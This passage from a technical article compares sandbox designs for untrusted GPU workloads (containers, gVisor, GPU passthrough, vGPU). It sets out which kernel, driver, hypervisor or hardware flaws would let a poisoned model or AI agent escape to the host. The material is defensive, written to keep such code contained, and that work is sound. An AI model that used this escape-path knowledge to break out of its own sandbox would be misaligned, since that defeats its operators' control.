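That is harder with GPUs, because a host usually can't move a running guest that has a physical GPU attached. Operators without live patches have to restart the host. Lukoshko (2026), in *Januscape and Bad Epoll*, told AlmaLinux users to reboot after installing the fixed kernels. On a GPU host, operators then have to wait for jobs to finish, just as they do on a container host that needs a new NVIDIA driver. Operators who use virtual machines still have to empty servers, but no longer because of bugs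 in NVIDIA's ordinary driver.

### gVisor inside a virtual machine

An operator can also use both boundaries. The host passes a GPU through to a virtual machine (VM), and the untrusted program runs under gVisor inside the VM. GPU workloads in Google's GKE Sandbox already run this way.

A poisoned model would have to defeat both layers to reach the host. The attack on CVE-2026-99312 started from root in a guest, and PwnEscape probably needs control of the guest's network driver, so gVisor would add a step to each. gVisor would also block the program's access to the GPU registers that can crash a host, unless the program took over the guest's kernel.

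gVisor can run in a guest without nested virtualization, so the operator can leave that feature off. Putting a second virtual machine inside the guest would require it, and would expose the host to bugs like CVE-2026-99312.

The inner sandbox helps only if the attacker doesn't already control the guest. A customer with root on a rented virtual machine can run code outside gVisor. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine therefore suits a company that runs AI agents or downloaded models in guests it manages. A provider that rents machines to strangers has to rely on the hypervisor to protect itself and its other customers, because gVisor inside a guest protects only the customer using it.

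Each tenant should also have a separate guest, because sandboxes in the same guest share its driver. Combining the designs uses more memory and requires the operator to maintain two sets of software, but the operator can test a driver and a matching gVisor version in one guest image before deploying them widely.

### Four designs against four kinds of flaw

The table shows what an attacker could reach with a single usable flaw. It assumes containers and gVisor run directly on a physical server, with the IOMMU on. Hypervisor flaws include bugs in other host code that serves guests, such as the network code behind PwnEscape.

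| Design | Linux kernel flaw, such as Copy Fail | NVIDIA driver flaw | Hypervisor flaw | GPU hardware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host's kernel | Host's kernel | Doesn't apply | Host's kernel, as GPUBreach showed |
| gVisor | Usually nothing outside the sandbox | Host's kernel, if nvproxy forwards the attack | Doesn't apply | Probably the host's kernel, but untested |
| Whole-GPU passthrough | Guest's kernel | Guest's kernel | Host's kernel or memory | Probably only the guest's kernel, though a tenant may crash the host |
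| vGPU | Guest's kernel | Guest's kernel, or the host if the Virtual GPU Manager has a flaw that guests can reach | Host's kernel or memory | Guest's kernel, with the risk to other guests and the host untested |
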